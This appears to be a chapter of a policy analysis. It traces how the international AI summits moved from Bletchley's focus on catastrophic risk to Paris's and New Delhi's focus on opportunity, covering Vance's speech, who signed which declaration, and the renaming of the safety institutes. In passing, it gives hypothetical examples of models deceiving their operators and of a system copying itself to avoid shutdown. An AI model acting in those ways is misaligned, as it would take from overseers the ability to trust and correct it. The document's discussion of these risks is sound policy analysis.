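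French policy had been moving this way for much longer. Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, and France had signed declarations about grave AI risks while playing down those risks at home. Pouget described the French position as opposition to the American and British "securitization" of AI, although the rules he cited were measures such as reporting duties, not emergency powers. He also wrote that the French commission considered concentration of power, disruption to jobs, and the loss of languages and cultures more important than extreme risk. Market concentration, jobs and linguistic diversity all appear in the Paris statement. This is good evidence that the French government's own views shaped the text, and that France had never fully shared the emphasis of the Bletchley Declaration, which it had signed.

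Events in Washington and China may explain the tone of the speeches better than they explain the agenda. Stargate gave Macron an investment figure to match, and The Independent's *‘Long live AI’* reported that DeepSeek's success had made the summit look like a chance for countries to compete for leadership. The new US administration may also have sought changes to the statement in the last weeks of drafting. If so, it had little success, because the passages on inclusion and the environment that it reportedly objected to were still there when it declined to sign. Without earlier drafts, one cannot rule out that some delegation removed a stronger sentence about risk in January.

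Worries about European competitiveness match the timing better. France had spent about €2.5 billion of public money on AI since 2018, and its organisers wrote openly about sovereignty and the need for Europe to invest faster. These worries help to explain the appeal of open models and the suspicion of rules that might favour American companies, but not why France worked so hard on a platform for public interest AI with Kenya, Chile and Nigeria. A wish to lead a wider coalition explains that better, and Pouget had argued that France was well placed to build such a coalition.

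Changes in what technology executives said are a weaker explanation. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analyses 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, coding each sentence for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. This trust generally increased after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and executives often acknowledged risks only to propose more technology as the solution. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, expressed a milder form of this trust at Paris, saying, "The biggest risk is missing out," according to the IEEE Computer Society.

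But ChatGPT came out a year before Bletchley, so the same change in the industry's language preceded both a summit about catastrophic harm and one about investment. Pérez-Urbina also found that executives disagreed widely and became more polarised, which fits the contrast between Pichai and Amodei. He deliberately made no claims about how their words affected society. Executives probably helped make optimism respectable, but there is no evidence that they persuaded France to change the agenda.

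The simplest explanation for the shift, though an incomplete one, is that Britain handed the summits on to governments with different priorities. South Korea had already broadened the agenda, and France, which had doubted the British approach, broadened it further and added its own industrial ambitions. But Britain was changing too. Weeks before Paris, its new government published an AI plan that, according to eWeek, put innovation first and scarcely mentioned safety. France's preferences also do not explain why so many other signatories of the Bletchley Declaration accepted a text with so little about severe risks. These signatories may have thought that AI safety institutes and the EU's new law were already dealing with those risks, or they may have cared more about access and growth all along.

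## Vance's Paris speech on opportunity and American leadership

The governments at Paris left severe risks out of their statement without explaining why. On 11 February 2025, the summit's second day, US Vice-President JD Vance told them that conferences like theirs were often "too risk averse". According to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, this was his first major policy speech since taking office. He argued that caution could deprive the world of a new industry and the United States of its lead. Five months later the White House quoted the speech in its AI plan, so the speech is better evidence of policy than most given at summits.

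### Four points and a concession

The transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) runs to about 2,360 words, which Vance delivered in fifteen and a half minutes. After thanking his hosts, he said his subject was AI opportunity and not safety, the word in the title of the first summit. Tech Brew (2025) took this as a deliberate contrast with Bletchley. Vance then announced four points:

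1. American AI as the world standard. The administration would keep American technology the "gold standard" and make the United States other countries' preferred partner. Companies would build the most powerful systems in America, with American chips.
2. Opposition to "excessive regulation". Vance said it could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He criticised two EU laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on personal data.
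3. Freedom from ideological bias. He promised that American AI would not become a tool for censorship, and mocked image generators that had portrayed George Washington as black.
4. A pro-worker path. AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings". Vance expected higher wages and promised workers a seat at the table in major federal decisions.

Vance used the word "safety" five times and "risk", in any form, three times. He called conferences risk-averse, said small firms were risking large fines under the GDPR, and wanted innovators to take "the risks necessary" for progress. None of these three uses referred to harm from AI. He did not mention AI-assisted biological weapons or models that evade human oversight, the dangers ministers had described at Seoul nine months earlier.

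Near the end, however, Vance said his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but added that "focus matters". He had said earlier that he wanted the internet to be safe, for example from people who prey on children. He was therefore arguing about priorities, and he didn't deny that AI could be dangerous. But he did not say which concerns remained or who should deal with them.

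Few people on either side noticed the concession. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Vance of opposing any precautions, a stronger position than the one in the transcript. The R Street Institute's enthusiastic review, *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, quoted the speech at length but left out the concession.

### The argument against putting safety first

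Vance argued that safety rules tend to favour established companies, that regulation could kill a young industry, and that countries win leadership in AI by building. He concluded that governments should concentrate on opportunity.

Vance supported the first premise by arguing that the people "most aggressively demanding" regulation were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. When a huge company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should check whether the rules would help the public or the company. This is sensible advice, because a company with a hundred lawyers can cope with a complicated rule more easily than two graduate students can. The French AI commission had voiced a similar suspicion a year earlier.

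Mowshowitz objected that the opposite was true, writing that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all strongly opposed the relevant regulations in public and in private. Outsiders cannot check what companies say in private, but at least one executive's public comments at the summit fit his account. The Los Angeles Times reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more". Vance's defenders could correctly reply that a company may call for regulation in general while fighting every actual bill, but then legislators learn little about a particular bill from large companies' past calls for rules. Legislators can also spare start-ups most of the cost by writing a law that applies only to large developers, as California later did.

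Tasioulas and colleagues, the Oxford ethicists, accepted the concern about fairness but thought it supported a different policy. If a few companies dominate AI, the obvious remedy is competition law. Vance had once called for the government to break up Google and had praised Lina Khan, who took a hard line on large companies as head of the Federal Trade Commission. By the time he spoke in Paris, her successor was signalling a retreat from her policies.

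Vance's best evidence that regulation could kill the AI industry was the GDPR. He said small firms faced endless compliance costs and some had blocked European users. R Street argued more broadly that layers of restrictive rules had discouraged innovation and investment across Europe. Regulation probably has had some effect, but Europe also has less venture capital and a more divided market than the United States, so comparing the two does not show how much of the gap between them comes from regulation.

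A more serious problem with this evidence is that the GDPR and the Digital Services Act were not written to prevent AI catastrophes, and the governments at Bletchley and Seoul had not agreed on any binding rules. Even if Vance was right about European law, his argument would not count against voluntary tests for dangerous abilities. The industry also did not look fragile. Vance cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, probably more than half of it in the United States. He credited light regulation for this, so the figure doesn't refute him, but an industry of that size could presumably afford some testing.

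Some safety rules may also help an industry grow. Ursula von der Leyen told the summit that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe". The White House later accepted part of this point in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which attributed the slow adoption of AI in fields such as health care partly to complex regulation, but also to distrust and a lack of clear standards for reducing risk. A hospital that cannot tell whether a diagnostic system is reliable may delay buying it, even if the law allows the purchase.

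Vance's best-known line is part of the third premise. He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building. He said this in a passage about energy, just after complaining that America's friends were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. He wanted power plants and chip factories, and he was right that training a leading model requires electricity and chips.

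But countries can build power plants and test models at the same time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published safety frameworks by then and were still among the leading developers. The best reply is that tests can delay a release and give a rival time to catch up. R Street argued that if regulation weakened Western companies, autocracies would fill the gap, and free speech and privacy would suffer worldwide. This is a reasonable concern about who controls the technology, but it does not address the danger of a model that its own developers cannot control, which the leading country would face first.

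Even if all three premises are true, they show only that caution has drawbacks. Whether it is still justified depends on how likely and how serious the harm might be. Sunak had argued in 2023 that even an unlikely catastrophe deserved precautions. Vance referred to AI only as something people might conceive of as dangerous, and did not estimate the risk himself. This omission is the weakest part of his argument, because someone who expects minor accidents and someone who fears a pandemic could agree with everything he said about the drawbacks of caution and still want opposite policies.

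### The threats Vance named

Vance was less relaxed about danger than his opening suggested. He named several threats, and he proposed a firm response to most of them.

| Threat | What Vance wanted to protect | His response |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian states that steal AI or use it for surveillance, propaganda and military power | The national security of the United States and other countries | Block these efforts and protect American AI and chips from theft |
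| Foreign rules on American technology companies | The companies and, he said, the countries making the rules | Refuse to accept them |
| Censorship and ideological bias | Citizens' freedom of speech | Keep American AI free of bias |
| Cheap technology from authoritarian suppliers | Other countries' control of their information infrastructure | Warn them against such deals |
| Too much caution about AI | Economic growth and the project of the American Founders | Focus on opportunity |

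Vance's examples made it fairly clear that he was targeting China, though he did not name the country, whose vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, also spoke at the summit. In Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance warns about subsidised security cameras and 5G equipment and claims that working with authoritarian regimes means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

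Vance was just as firm with allies. Responding to reports that foreign governments might tighten their rules for American technology companies, he said the United States "cannot and will not accept that". The Los Angeles Times reported that he had previously suggested Washington might rethink its NATO commitments if Europe cracked down on Elon Musk's social media platform X. Tasioulas and colleagues objected that if "America First" is more than crude self-interest, other countries must also be free to put their own values first, including in how they regulate speech.

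Vance ended the speech with a story about holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones. He added that if countries held themselves back on AI, they would change the future of the project Lafayette and the American Founders had begun.

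Here Vance wanted to protect a civilization that France and the United States had built together, which is larger than a state but narrower than humanity. He saw too much caution as the threat to it. Kamala Harris, his predecessor as vice president, had instead spoken of threats to humanity's very existence from AI-assisted attacks, in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit.

The sword comparison works well for theft and misuse but not for accidents or loss of control, because a sword does nothing unless somebody picks it up. The governments at Bletchley had warned of harm that could be "deliberate or unintentional", and unintentional harm can happen no matter who controls the AI. Vance did accept that AI could endanger whole populations if adversaries had it, saying that they might obtain capabilities "that threaten all of our people".

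A government's aim in AI safety affects whom it will work with. Suppose American testers discover that a common training method makes models deceive their operators. If the aim is to protect humanity, they have a good reason to tell Chinese developers, since a Chinese accident could hurt everyone. But telling them could look like helping a rival if the aim is to protect America's lead. Nathan Sears had described this conflict between human and national survival in general terms, and on AI Vance chose the national side.

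### Supporters and critics

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called Vance's speech "brilliant". R Street, which favours light regulation, said Vance had "reset" the global discussion. Business groups were pleased too. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, praised the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" but complained that Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were considering European-style AI laws. He wanted Congress to set a single national strategy.

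Some people welcomed the change of subject but still wanted to manage AI's risks. In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that he was "thrilled" by the government's focus on opportunity. He argued that AI is not inherently unsafe and that people should talk about using it responsibly. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, was glad that existential risk had lost its place on the agenda. But he thought governments should keep testing models for help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and disinformation. He regretted that the United States had not signed the Paris statement, because signing would have helped to push existential risk aside for good.

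Someone can reject fears of extinction and still support catastrophic-risk policy. MacCarthy, for example, dismissed those fears but wanted more work on several of the dangers that governments had named at Bletchley and Seoul.

Mowshowitz, the fiercest critic, thought Vance had chosen a path that would get everyone killed, a conclusion that depends on Mowshowitz's own view of how dangerous advanced AI will be. He also attacked the claim that AI would never replace human beings, pointing out that translators were already losing work. Responding to the summit as a whole, Stuart Russell said, "You cannot have innovation without safety," and Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute, complained that the process begun at Bletchley had been "guillotined". Pierre Vandier, a French admiral and senior NATO commander, warned that people would one day have to find ways to control AI "or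 else we will lose control of everything".

Tasioulas and colleagues liked the idea of AI that supports workers, which appeared in both Vance's speech and the Paris statement, but doubted that it would happen without stronger unions, competition policy and incentives for companies to build that kind of AI. Vance said what he expected AI to do for workers but very little about how the government would make it happen.

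### From the speech to the Action Plan

In Paris, Vance mentioned that the administration was developing an AI action plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. The plan's introduction quotes his warning that restricting AI would benefit incumbents and paralyse a promising technology, and repeats his phrase "gold standard". The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, described the policy goals as non-binding. However, some had legal force from the start because, according to Time, Donald Trump issued three executive orders covering faster permits for large AI infrastructure, exports of American AI and a ban on federal purchases of AI with "partisan bias".

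The White House took up all four of Vance's points. It proposed to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications, and to pressure them into matching American export controls. Federal agencies were to look for regulations that hindered AI and change or repeal them. The government's standards institute would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. For workers, the White House proposed training and a research hub to study AI's effects on jobs. It repeated that AI would complement people's work and not replace it, but it also recommended funding to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, which is hard to reconcile with Vance's claim that AI would never replace people.

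The administration had less success against regulation outside its control. Construction Dive reported that earlier that month, the Senate had removed a ban on state AI rules from a large budget bill. The White House then suggested that agencies could limit AI funding to states with burdensome rules, but said it would not interfere with "prudent laws". Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an analysis for companies, warned that the administration might be unable to free developers from state and foreign rules. California's law on catastrophic-risk frameworks took effect less than six months later.

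The White House was much more specific about severe risks than Vance had been. It wrote that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks" in the near future, including help with cyber-attacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, to work with developers to test frontier models for these dangers. It expected the risks in American models to be a "preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have. It also admitted that engineers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, and proposed a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems.

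The proposals on biology were even stricter. They would require any institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The summit declarations contained no such mandatory measure on biological risk.

These passages give some substance to Vance's remark that safety concerns had not gone out of the window. They also fit his way of describing danger, because the White House discussed severe risks mainly as threats to American security, in a document about winning a race. It proposed sharing protective measures with allies and bringing those allies into its export control system, but it did not propose working with China to manage a common danger.

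In April 2026, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies about the security of their models and how to respond to cyber-attacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cited CNBC. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reported that a White House briefing on Mythos, which could find flaws in widely used software, had worried Vance. He reportedly told the executives, "We all need to work together on this."

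Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* contrasted this concern with the Paris speech. The two do differ, but the fear of hackers and the informal call to executives are both compatible with what Vance had said in Paris. His sword comparison is harder to reconcile with the fact that Mythos came from an American company, because the danger had then first appeared in what he would have called the right hands.

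## What refusing or signing a declaration shows

Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement, and Britain's refusal looked especially odd because it had founded the series of summits. Britain complained that the text did too little about security, while the United States gave no official reason, so the refusals don't necessarily share a motive or show that both governments had stopped worrying about dangerous AI. A year later, both signed a declaration in New Delhi that did not mention severe risks.

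### Who signed in Paris

The French presidency's copy of the statement numbers 58 countries but lists Estonia twice, so it names only 57. Fifteen organisations follow, including the UN and the AI company Hugging Face. A list published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes Estonia once and adds Cambodia, making 58 countries. With the EU and the African Union Commission, the total is 60.

Journalists who reported 58 were therefore counting countries, and a total of 60 usually included the two unions. Three days after the summit, TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) reported 61 countries. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counted 61 countries and the two unions, for a total of 63 signatories. Late signatures probably explain the three extra countries, since Reuters reported that the French presidency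 expected more governments to sign in the hours after the announcement.

All 27 EU member states signed. The Council of the European Union recorded that they had approved the text together before the summit, so their signatures are closer to one decision than to 27.

China also signed the Paris declaration, after staying out of the ministers' statement on severe risks at Seoul. It had accepted the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so its choices at Seoul and Paris may not mean that it will only sign milder texts.

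Some other countries that had signed at Bletchley, including Saudi Arabia and the Philippines, are on neither list from Paris. RUSI wrote that several participants in the Bletchley process had refused to sign. But most of these absences have no public explanation, and a country may be missing from a list because nobody with the authority to sign was there.

### Britain's complaint about security

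The British government explained its refusal the same day. A spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said ministers agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance". The spokesperson also said the text did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security" and the challenge AI poses to it.

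Both complaints fit the text. The Paris statement lists many questions about governance but does not explain which body should deal with them. It calls for AI to be "secure" but does not contain the word "security", and it does not cover how governments should respond if, for example, a hostile state used AI to attack hospitals.

However, Britain's objections were not only about danger. Downing Street said the text did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The minister responsible for AI was vaguer, saying there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with", as quoted in *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025).

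Critics found this unconvincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British AI and data research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued that the refusal damaged Britain's credibility (*UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, 2025). Others suspected that Britain wanted to please Washington. In LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025), the minister Alex Norris denied that Britain was simply following the United States and said the government based its decisions on "what's best for the British people".

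On 29 April 2025, Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government would have needed to remove to sign the declaration. The science minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with the "precise details" and pointed to the work of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). The Earl of Effingham asked again on 7 July. Twycross (2025), a minister at the culture department, replied to him in a letter that repeated the February explanation almost word for word, without identifying a passage. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, and intended to introduce AI legislation.

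RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* interpreted the refusal more favourably. It suggested that the refusal and Britain's continued spending on AI governance could mean the government was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley. This is possible, but the government spoke of national security and opportunity, not of a shared danger to humanity, and never publicly asked for the Bletchley warning to return.

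Britain may also have been following Washington. It refused at the same time as the United States and could not say exactly what was wrong with the text. But its reasons did not change in five months, and it signed a separate agreement on sustainability, one of the subjects the Americans reportedly objected to. A government only copying the Americans would probably have avoided that agreement too.

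### What is known about the American reasons

The US government did not publish a reason for not signing. Reuters wrote on the day that the government had not immediately explained its decision, and the Law Gazette, a magazine for British lawyers, wrote that it had declined to explain. Any explanation therefore has to come from other statements and from the press.

The closest official evidence of why the United States did not sign in Paris is Vance's speech, in which he attacked excessive regulation and foreign rules for American technology companies. The best-known explanation in the press is the statement's wording, and LBC mentioned reports that the United States objected to terms such as "inclusive" and "sustainable", which are both in the title. RUSI called a similar explanation "widely speculated" and presented it as only part of the reason.

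A year later, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled Vance's speech but did not explain the refusal, though two of his complaints match the Paris text closely. He criticised "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", and the participants at Paris had written at length about sustainability and inequality. He also accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", and governments at Paris had reaffirmed their commitment to start that dialogue.

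The administration therefore probably disliked both the social and environmental language and the support for the UN. This is an inference from a speech Kratsios gave a year later, and he may have been describing views that hardened after Paris.

Fear of catastrophic-risk language is a much less likely reason, because the statement had almost none.

The Law Gazette concluded that the British and American governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". Britain wanted more about security in the text, while the American government opposed international regulation and probably wanted less about governance and inclusion. The two refusals cannot both count as a retreat from concern about risk, because Britain's official reason was itself a concern about risk. Any evidence that governments retreated at Paris is in the text that 58 countries signed.

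### New Delhi, where both governments signed

The AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). By 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed its declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). Colombia has also signed, so India's Ministry of External Affairs now lists 90 countries.

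The signatories include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Russia and Ukraine both signed, and so did Iran and Israel. Governments with so little in common can agree more easily on a text that requires very little of them, as this one does. Participants "take note" of a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook for training workers. They describe nearly all of these as voluntary.

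The following table uses the same counting rule as the earlier Paris table. It also leaves out section headings, which the Paris statement does not have.

| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate length in words | 790 | 890 |
| catastrophic | 0 | 0 |
| frontier | 0 | 0 |
| risk | 1 | 0 |
| safety | 4 | 0 |
| security | 0 | 2 |
| governance | 5 | 0 |
| inclusive | 4 | 0 |
| sustainable | 6 | 0 |
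| innovation | 3 | 3 |
| voluntary | 1 | 10 |

The New Delhi Declaration has no catastrophic-risk language, and the words "harm", "danger" and "threat" do not appear in it. In the closest passage, under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", participants call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for trust and economic benefits. They add that it remains important to understand "the potential security aspects", but do not say what these are. They mention humanity three times, always as the beneficiary of AI, whereas the Bletchley signatories, who did warn of catastrophe, did not use the word "humanity".

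The words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which reportedly bothered the United States at Paris, have also disappeared, along with "governance" and any mention of the UN. The participants still wrote about access for poorer countries and the energy that AI consumes, but called for "energy efficient" systems rather than "sustainable" ones. These omissions fit the press explanation of the American refusal well, but they don't show that American diplomats removed the words, because India may never have included them.

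Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* called the American endorsement noteworthy because the Trump administration had criticised multilateral organisations and withdrawn from several. Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He warned governments against international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or took away their self-determination, and said a focus on "speculative risks" would hold back competition and isolate developing countries.

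Kratsios's speech is compatible with the American signature. He said policy frameworks that protect the public were necessary to earn people's trust, but thought national governments should write them, preferably for particular sectors and uses. In the declaration, participants promised to respect national sovereignty and did not create a body with power over anyone. It is harder to explain why Kratsios did not consider the declaration purely symbolic as well, since Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that it contained no concrete commitments.

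One possible answer is that the symbolism suited American policy. The participants praised the "wide-scale adoption" of AI and wanted every country to be able to deploy it. Kratsios had come to New Delhi with an export programme for American chips, models and applications. He announced new financing for developing countries and a version of the Peace Corps that would send technical volunteers to help them use AI. If Kenya's government promises to adopt AI faster, for example, it may buy from an American company.

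Britain's signature is harder to explain, because its complaints about Paris apply at least as well to New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration mentions security twice, but only as a quality of AI systems, such as how hard a model is for hackers to steal, and does not discuss threats to countries. It does not clarify global governance either, though British officials could argue that a text with no plans for governance has nothing to clarify. Refusing would also have left Britain as the only G7 country outside the agreement. Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits, which gives some support to the critics' suspicion, but two summits are too few to settle the matter.

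### Two promises from companies

AI companies made a separate set of promises on 19 February. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among them, as well as the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. There were two commitments, which IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* describes:

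1. Companies will study how people use AI in practice, using anonymised and aggregated data. The results should help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity. For example, a company might report that accountants in India use its model mostly to check invoices, which would help a ministry decide what to teach trainees.
2. Companies will strengthen tests of how well their models work in different languages and cultural settings.

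The second promise addressed a gap in testing and could make models safer. A model that refuses to answer a question in English about how to make a poison might answer it in a language its developers have barely tested, and a company that tests only in English would not find out. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) called the promise the first of its kind and credited it to years of research and advocacy, but noted that it was not binding.

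Neither of the New Delhi commitments directly concerns severe risk or includes anything like the thresholds that companies had accepted at Seoul. They added to the Seoul pledges, which several of the same companies had signed, and did not cancel them. The Seoul pledges still mattered most for catastrophic risk, and someone who counted only the latest summit's commitments would miss them.

### What signatures are evidence of

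The table shows what four governments did at each summit. For Seoul, it uses the ministerial statement, in which governments described severe risks in the most detail.

| | Bletchley | Seoul, ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
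| France | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The United States and Britain have identical signing records, although their governments seem to have had opposite objections at Paris. France signed every declaration despite its doubts about extreme risks. The United States and Britain also both changed government between Seoul and Paris, so even a clear change in whether a country signs may come from an election rather than new thinking about AI.

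A signature shows that a government was willing to put its name to particular words. A signature matters most when those words are specific or inconvenient. At Bletchley, China and the United States both accepted that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm, and other governments can quote that statement back to them. A signature matters much less when the text is so general that almost nobody could object, as in New Delhi.

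Signing a text that leaves out a concern is even weaker evidence of a change in position, since the signer may still care about it. Australia signed at Paris, and its Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented the statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations (*Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, 2025). That description may have been generous, given how little the text contained about severe risks, but it shows that at least one government did not think it was abandoning its earlier position.

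A refusal shows more than a signature, because signing a voluntary text is usually the easy choice and a government that refuses faces criticism. Something about the text, or the politics around it, must have mattered enough for the government to accept that criticism. The refusal alone does not show what it was, which is why the British explanation and Washington's silence matter so much. A country's absence from the list of signatories shows even less. Seven countries that signed at Paris, including Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand, are not on the New Delhi list, and there is no good reason to think that all seven had changed their minds about AI.

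A government's domestic policy is usually better evidence of what it fears than whether it signs a declaration. The United States published its AI Action Plan, which proposed tests for severe risks, after refusing to sign in Paris and before signing in New Delhi. The two lists of signatories alone don't show that the American government was worried about such risks.

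## The move from AI safety to AI security

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The US institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, and the international network of institutes later did the same. The British and US governments said they would keep testing models for the most dangerous abilities, but they changed which other harms the institutes study, whom the work is meant to protect and who sees the results.

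### What governments mean by AI security

Governments now use "AI security" to mean protecting a country, its people and its infrastructure from serious harm involving advanced AI, especially deliberate harm by criminals, terrorists or hostile states. "AI safety" is broader and covers any harm from AI, intended or not, to individuals, a society or humanity.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients a doctor should see first. If the system underestimates how ill older women are, that is a safety problem but not a security problem. If a criminal uses another model to write a program that locks the hospital's records, that is a security problem. A system that copies itself to another server to avoid being switched off is harder to classify, because nobody has attacked the hospital, but Kyle counted loss of human control as a security risk.

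| | AI safety | AI security |
|---|---|---|
| What governments want to protect | Individuals, society and, in the extreme case, humanity | The nation and its citizens; in the United States, also the AI industry |
| From what | Misuse, accidents, bias and loss of control | Hostile states, terrorists and criminals; in Britain, also loss of control |
| Who does the work | Government scientists with universities, companies and civil society | Government scientists with defence, intelligence and interior ministries |

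The term also has an older, technical meaning. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* defines AI security as protecting AI models, systems and infrastructure from outside threats and malicious actors. Governments used "security" in much the same sense in New Delhi. The two meanings overlap because a stolen model can be used against the country it came from. But even perfect protection against theft would not stop a paying customer from using a model to plan a poisoning.

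### The British institute

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government described the institute's first mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute's scope included both safety and security. The government planned four kinds of test, which can be compared with what Kyle said about the institute in February 2025.

| Subject of the tests | Plan in November 2023 | Kyle's account in February 2025 |
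|---|---|---|
| Help with cyber-attacks and with chemical or biological weapons | Included | Kept, with a larger role for defence and cyber-security agencies |
| Weak safeguards | Included | Kept |
| Loss of human control | Included | Kept |
| Effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and loss of trust in institutions | Included | No work on bias or free speech; a new team on criminal misuse |

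In the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. This was true of three of the institute's four areas of work. The fourth had included biased answers and systemic discrimination, but the press release ruled out a focus on bias. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was handling such matters elsewhere, for instance through a scheme that supports new ways to reduce discrimination. That work is useful, but it does not replace checking an unreleased frontier model for bias.

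The new criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The team's subjects include the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The defence ministry's science laboratory also helps the institute assess whether a model's scientific abilities could have military or criminal uses.

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle spoke in national terms, of "risks to our people, their way of life" and the country's sovereignty. He did not speak of humanity, as his predecessor had when she introduced the institute. But his language about extreme risk was at least as strong as Bletchley's, even though the institute's new name did not reflect this. He said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided at all costs. He also cited Yoshua Bengio's scientific report, which the governments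 in Paris had left out of their statement that same week.

He also reported that, in the institute's tests, AI models had performed at PhD level on chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, and that every model tested was vulnerable to attempts to bypass its safeguards. These findings support his claim that the risks were serious, although a model that answers exam questions well may still be of limited help in a laboratory.

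The response he described was routine. He said testing was "not a barrier to market access", and the institute gained no power to stop a release. But he wanted it to test models from any country, and he said the government would share the results with allies and could not discuss them publicly. In 2023 the government had promised to make the institute's work "available to the world", while allowing for some secrecy. If the institute now finds that a Chinese model can explain how to make a nerve agent, the British government will probably tell the US government but may not tell the developer.

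Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, thinks the institute has abandoned safety and now deals only with security risks. She points out that it replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and removed references to unequal outcomes. The mandate did become narrower, but Kyle kept loss of control in it, which does not fit her definition of security because it need not involve an attacker. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and described its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Apart from the institute's name, there is little in that description to indicate a change from safety to security.

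### The American centre and the network

The American change went further. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He then gave the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as CAISI, a list of tasks that was mostly about national security:

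- It would make voluntary agreements with companies and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
- It would assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and look for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system.
- It would work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.
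- It would represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help to ensure that the United States dominated international AI standards.

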